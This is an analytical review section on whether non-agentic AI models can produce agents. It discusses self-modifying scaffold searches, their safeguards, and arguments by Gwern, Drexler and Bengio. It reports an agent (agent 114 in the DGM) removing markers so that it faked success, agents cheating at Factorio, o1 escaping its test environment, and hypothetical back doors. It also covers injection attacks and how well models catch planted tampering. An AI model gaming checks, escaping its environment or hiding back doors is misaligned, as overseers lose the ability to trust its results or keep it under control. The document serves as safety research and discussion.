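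An archive may help a search recover from such declines. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) searches for scaffolds that stay useful while resisting injection attacks, which try to insert an attacker's instructions into what the agent reads. With 128 attempts at new scaffolds, a tree search that could return to earlier versions found one on which 9.3% of attacks succeeded. A search along a single line of descent reached a low of 28.0%, but the rate had risen to 44.1% by its last scaffold.

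### What the safeguards cover

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, kept every version of the code, and monitored the changes. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But these measures didn't prevent agent 114 from removing the markers, because the edit stayed inside the sandbox and didn't take unusually long.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) protects the scoring more directly. Its software copies the tests, task definitions and scoring program before every edit and restores them afterwards, undoing any changes. The agents run without network access, in containers that never include the held-out tasks. The paper still disregards its high security score on the search tasks, because objective hacking would produce the same result, and relies instead on tasks that the designer never saw. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues,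 2026) likewise lets the designer see only 160 validation tasks, then freezes the final scaffold and tests it on 448 others.

| Safeguard | What it covers | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to other files and systems | No harm reported in the DGM, but agent 114 cheated inside its sandbox |
| Time limit | Endless loops and runaway use of computing | Doesn't restrict what the agent does within the time |
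| Hidden checks | Edits aimed at a known test | Less objective hacking in the DGM, but agent 114 got past a hidden check |
| Restored scoring files | Edits to the tests or the scoring program | Undoes such edits automatically, but doesn't protect logs that the agent writes |
| Recorded lineage | Tracing a bad change and returning to an earlier version | Helped researchers find agent 114's edit |
| Human review | Faults that no automatic check looks for | Exposed agent 114's false success, but gets harder as changes grow |

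An agent may delete safety restrictions that are part of its scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* therefore keeps every safeguard, including a scan of test records for objective hacking, in parts that the agent can't modify. Robeyns and colleagues, who built SICA, suggest also requiring each new version of an agent to pass safety tests before it makes the next edit. Such tests should probably measure helpfulness too, since AgentBreeder produced scaffolds that refused requests.

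### Reading what the machine wrote

Robeyns and colleagues think a key safeguard is observability, which means that people can oversee every part of the system. If the model's weights stay fixed, each change is code or text that a person can read. They think this provides strong protection, except in systems that also retrain the model.

The case of agent 114 supports them, since Sakana AI says the record of changes let the researchers catch the problem quickly. But a perfect score after two edits is an obvious reason to look. An edit halfway through a long run that added 2 points without making the agent better at the task would attract much less attention.

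People may also struggle to keep up with the code, even if they can read it. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand or control. Srikanth and colleagues already describe AIDE²'s agents as hard to interpret, and they can't tell which components matter. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed a choice. Reviewers also have to read such useless code and work out that it is harmless.

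Models can do some of this reading, but they are much better at judging a suspicious passage than at finding one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 80.0% of the cases correctly when Wang and colleagues pointed out the lines in question, and found 58.7% of the planted tampering when it had to search the whole change. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, but it also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits and cost about 31 times as much as Luna. Smaller changes would presumably be easier to check, so RRSI's limit on the number of edits per round could also help reviewers.

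## How agent-like the designer is, and how agent-like its product

The experiments so far suggest that keeping a model non-agentic wouldn't be enough to prevent agents from being built, but they don't test this very directly. People asked the designer models to build or improve agents, and most of those models were already part of a system that works like an agent.

The meaning of "non-agentic" also isn't obvious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but developers usually make it so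 by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and most of the other designers have had this training, so by this standard they were not fully non-agentic, even when they had no tools.

### Three ways to use a model as a designer

| Kind of designer | Example | What the model does | Where feedback comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single completion | MAS-GPT | Writes one program per question | Only in preparing the training data, which took more than 450,000 test runs |
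| Model inside a human-written loop | Meta Agent Search | Writes and revises code in three to eight separate calls | A script runs the code and returns errors and scores |
| Tool-using agent | Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) | Reads files, runs commands and edits code in whatever order it chooses | The agent sees the output of each command, and a script tests the new version |

In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o has no memory between calls. But GPT-4o and the script together pursue a goal, try things and react to the results, which is roughly what an agent does. In the search on grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues trace the winning agent's feedback mechanism to ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, so the search as a whole could build up a design that no single call had planned. Building on earlier agents may not have been necessary, though, since El and colleagues found that the search did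 as well when the designer couldn't see them.

Tool-using designers have produced the strongest agents so far. The Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent solved 93.3% of the Polyglot programming exercises, while MAS-GPT's programs only answer short questions. But this isn't a fair comparison of the three kinds, because the tool-using designers mostly had newer models and larger budgets, and their developers wanted coding agents, which can't work without tools.

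Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the DGM with a fixed designer and describe it as replicating the approach of Hu and colleagues. But the fixed designer was the DGM's starting agent, which has a command line and a file editor, while the designer in Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search has neither. The experiment therefore measures the effect of self-modification but doesn't isolate the contribution of the tools.

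A fair test would have one model work in each of the three ways, with the same starting code, number of tokens and number of test runs. Tools would probably matter more as the code got longer, because a designer that can't run anything can't find out what it has broken. Even with tools, nearly half of the DGM's edits produced an agent that could no longer edit code.

Repeated attempts can make up for some of this. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of containing a working agent, the chance that at least one of 30 works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The model needs no tools to produce the replies, but a person or a script has to run the candidates and keep a good one.

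### How much the product does by itself

| | MAS-GPT's program for the dipole question | Best grid-puzzle agent from Meta Agent Search | Best SWE-bench agent from the DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Researchers, through the training examples | Researchers, in the designer's prompt | Researchers, who supplied an agent to improve |
| Where its task comes from | The user's question | The puzzle | A problem statement in the prompt |
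| How it adapts | Runs code and compares four solutions | Tests its programs and revises them | Chooses each command after seeing the last result |

Only the DGM's agent makes its own plan while it works. The other two follow a procedure in which the designer has already done most of the planning. In all three, much of the skill comes from the frozen model, which is why the DGM agent's score varies so much between models.

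None of the three keeps its goal after the task ends. Prime Agent's notes and skills outlast a session, but they mostly record how to do things. Bengio and colleagues think that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that tracks what the agent is pursuing. A scaffold with permanent memory could provide that state if something wrote a goal into it.

### One scaffold, three prompts

If the prompt for the DGM's agent contains the location of SymPy's source code and the report of the kernS bug, the agent will open the file and try to repair the function.

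The DGM modifies itself by running its agent as it would to fix a bug, but with the agent's own source code as the location and a request, such as for a tool that can view selected lines of a file, in place of the bug report. The agent's goal, the files it reads and the result that counts as success are different, but the model's weights, the tools, the loop and the rules for retrying are the same. The agent doesn't need any drive to improve itself, and the self-modification would stop if the script stopped sending it such prompts.

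A third prompt could ask the agent to write more tests for kernS and leave the function alone. But the scaffold rejects any repair that changes only test files. The agent's goal therefore comes partly from the prompt and partly from the scaffold, which retains a standard for success from the benchmark that guided the search.

### From "can write an agent" to "will become dangerous"

People who say that non-agentic AI can yield agents may be making any of four claims. The first is that a model can write a working agent when asked. The second is that it will write one even when asked only for a solution to a problem. The third is that the agent will be more goal-directed or more capable than the model that wrote it. The fourth is that the agent will have goals that nobody requested.

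There is good evidence that models can write agents on request. MAS-GPT wrote simple ones in a single completion, and the models in *HarnessDev* built much larger scaffolds, though they worked inside existing coding agents. People still supplied the worker models and the means of running the code. Both are easy to get, so I doubt that needing them would stop many people.

Only some products are more agentic than their designers. MAS-GPT can only write text, so the programs it produces have more affordances than it does. In the DGM, however, parents and children are the same kind of agent. Bengio and colleagues note that even a model trained only to predict text can serve a goal if a scaffold puts the goal into each prompt and treats each reply as an action. Such a scaffold adds affordances and goal-directedness, but the intelligence still comes mostly from the model's weights.

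Running the product on a weaker model than the designer's limits how capable it can be, as with the agents that GPT-4o designed for GPT-3.5. A product can outperform the designer's model working alone if it runs on the same model and has useful tools. It can also do this by calling a stronger model, as Gödel Agent did when it had no restrictions, but then most of the extra ability comes from the stronger model.

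The evidence on unrequested goals is more mixed. The DGM's agent 114 removed the markers used to detect invented tool use. This objective hacking shows that a search can favour behaviour its developers had ruled out. Prime Agent's skills for cheating at Factorio carried over to later runs, which is closer to a lasting tendency. But the cheating served the assigned task, building a productive factory, and neither case establishes that the agent had an independent aim. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can't be modified by the agent and can halt the rest.

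### Asking for a solution and getting an agent

A model that supplied agents nobody had asked for would be more worrying. The post *Tools want to become agents* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose someone asks a "tool AI", which only gives advice, for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it may be better at the work than anyone else involved. So the best plan may be to have the AI do the work, which means turning it into an agent.

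The argument can apply to an AI that doesn't want anything, but only if the AI searches thoroughly for the best plan. A language model can give a typical or helpful-sounding answer without doing such a search. The user can also rule out plans that give the AI more control, and a person still has to carry out the plan. Being able to devise such a plan doesn't seem to make a system an agent if it has no way to act on the plan and no preference about whether anyone follows it.

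Bengio and colleagues have a related concern about asking an otherwise non-agentic system for plans. Picking the plans most likely to succeed could have much the same effect as maximizing a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the system may also return a plan that exploits a loophole in them.

This could also happen in a more ordinary way. If someone asks for help sorting hundreds of emails a day, a sensible answer is a program that calls a language model on each new message and acts on the reply. The user may never have thought of the program as an agent.

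Gödel Agent gives mixed evidence of a bias towards agents. Its search program for the Game of 24 was less agent-like than what it started with, but in mathematics it brought in a stronger model. Gödel Agent is itself an agent and had instructions to improve itself, so these cases don't show what a model without tools would propose. To test that, one could give such a model a range of problems without mentioning agents, and count how many of its solutions call a model in a loop and act on the results. The range should include problems that a simple script could easily solve. If the model wrote agents for those too, it would have a bias towards agents.

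### Gwern: the pressure to make tools into agents

Even if models never produce agents unprompted, people may keep asking for them. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this demand is strong enough to make tool AI unstable. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who compared a safe advanced AI to Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the user its calculation, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. On this account, they differ only in the last step, which programmers can change.

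Gwern argues on economic grounds that keeping a person involved slows the process down. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a coding model takes five seconds to write each command and a person takes five seconds to approve it, even an infinitely fast model would only double the speed. The faster the model gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding much. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding the games.

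Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent that takes no actions is just a tool, so the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A system that can choose its own data may also learn much faster. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. It needs on the order of 100 randomly placed examples, but only seven if it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. Gwern sees the same advantage in systems that choose how long to compute, which examples to train on, or how to design a neural network.

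I find the economic argument more convincing than the comparison of the best agent with the best tool, which doesn't account for how hard the best agent is to find. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. A neural network makes a choice in this sense when it attends to one part of its input more than another, but that doesn't mean it is pursuing anything in the outside world. Current models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is closer to Gwern's description of a tool, but their later training involves a great deal of trial and error. Their success therefore doesn't clearly favour either side.

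The design experiments give the intelligence argument some support. The designer in Meta-Harness did much better when it could search full records of earlier attempts, but having only their code and scores didn't help. Being able to act seems to help a designer mainly when there is informative material to find.

A more recent piece, *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, extends Gwern's side of the argument from scaffolds to model weights. It argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, a developer can't count on a highly capable model to stay non-agentic just because it has no scaffold. The piece also points out that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because users want it,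 as one would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

### Drexler: agents as products of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that in automated AI research, agents are "useful products, not necessary components". In Drexler's model, advanced AI consists of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating text or designing a component. Developing new AI systems is another of these services. A system can create a new capability by building a separate program, without changing itself, so each improvement can help produce the next without any self-improving agent.

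The argument depends on the claim that optimizing an AI for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Designing a translation system with a given computer in a given time doesn't require open-ended activity in the world, and neither does designing the system that designs it. Drexler adds that strong optimization can make a system safer by making it narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a translation system that has to be fast and cheap has no spare capacity for planning routes. Optimization has this effect only if the objective penalizes wasted resources and unwanted side effects.

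Meta Agent Search and AFlow fit this picture quite well. Each has a fixed designer, a limited budget and a script that determines when the search stops. The DGM also partly supports Drexler's view, because most of its improvement didn't require self-modification.

These designers are harder to describe as narrow because they are general-purpose language models. The same model can translate, write code or run an agent, depending on its prompt. Limiting the task also doesn't ensure that the designer pursues the right objective. Agent 114 is an example from a search with a very limited task.

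Drexler doesn't claim that bounded services would prevent dangerous agents. The services could equally well build general, autonomous agents that modify themselves, and people may deliberately create agents with open-ended goals such as making money. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent, and Drexler sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. Drexler's position is therefore compatible with the claim that non-agentic AI can yield agents. Drexler and Gwern disagree mainly about what people will gain from general agents once a large set of services can do the same work.

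Practice at AI companies so far fits parts of both views. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, as Gwern expected, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. But no system can yet design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and companies are gradually automating separate tasks, as Drexler described.

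### The Scientist AI and its possible uses

Bengio and colleagues propose building a powerful AI that explains the world but has no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y, given a question X. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. Because each question has only one correct probability, the system should also be unable to choose an answer for its effect on the world.

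Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous loss of control requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the risk. The Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances, in case one restriction failed. In practice, a neural network can only approximate the correct probabilities, and they acknowledge that agency might still emerge in ways they haven't foreseen.

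They also acknowledge that someone could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have an external scaffold carry out the answers. Adding each new observation to the next question would give the system awareness of its situation. The same kind of loop turns a language model into a coding agent, and nothing inside the Scientist AI would have to change.

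One use Bengio and colleagues propose for the system is helping researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. They argue that an untrusted agent would be a bad choice for this work because it might hide a back door in the code to serve its own goals. They think a safe agent may be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one, which hostile actors could make from a non-agentic AI.

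The main technical protection is a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that checks questions, answers and proposed actions. It estimates the probability that an output would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the output if that probability is above a set threshold. The threshold should be stricter when the estimate is uncertain.

Such a check is hard to apply to scaffolds. The DGM's agent could repair SymPy or attack someone's server with much the same tools, depending on the prompt someone gives it after the code is written. A guardrail that checks only the code would have to block many useful agents or let through some that people will misuse. Bengio and colleagues also want to check each action while an agent is running, which would catch more misuse. But this works only if the person running the agent installs the guardrail, and anyone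 can copy a scaffold and run it with another model. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't remove these risks, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.
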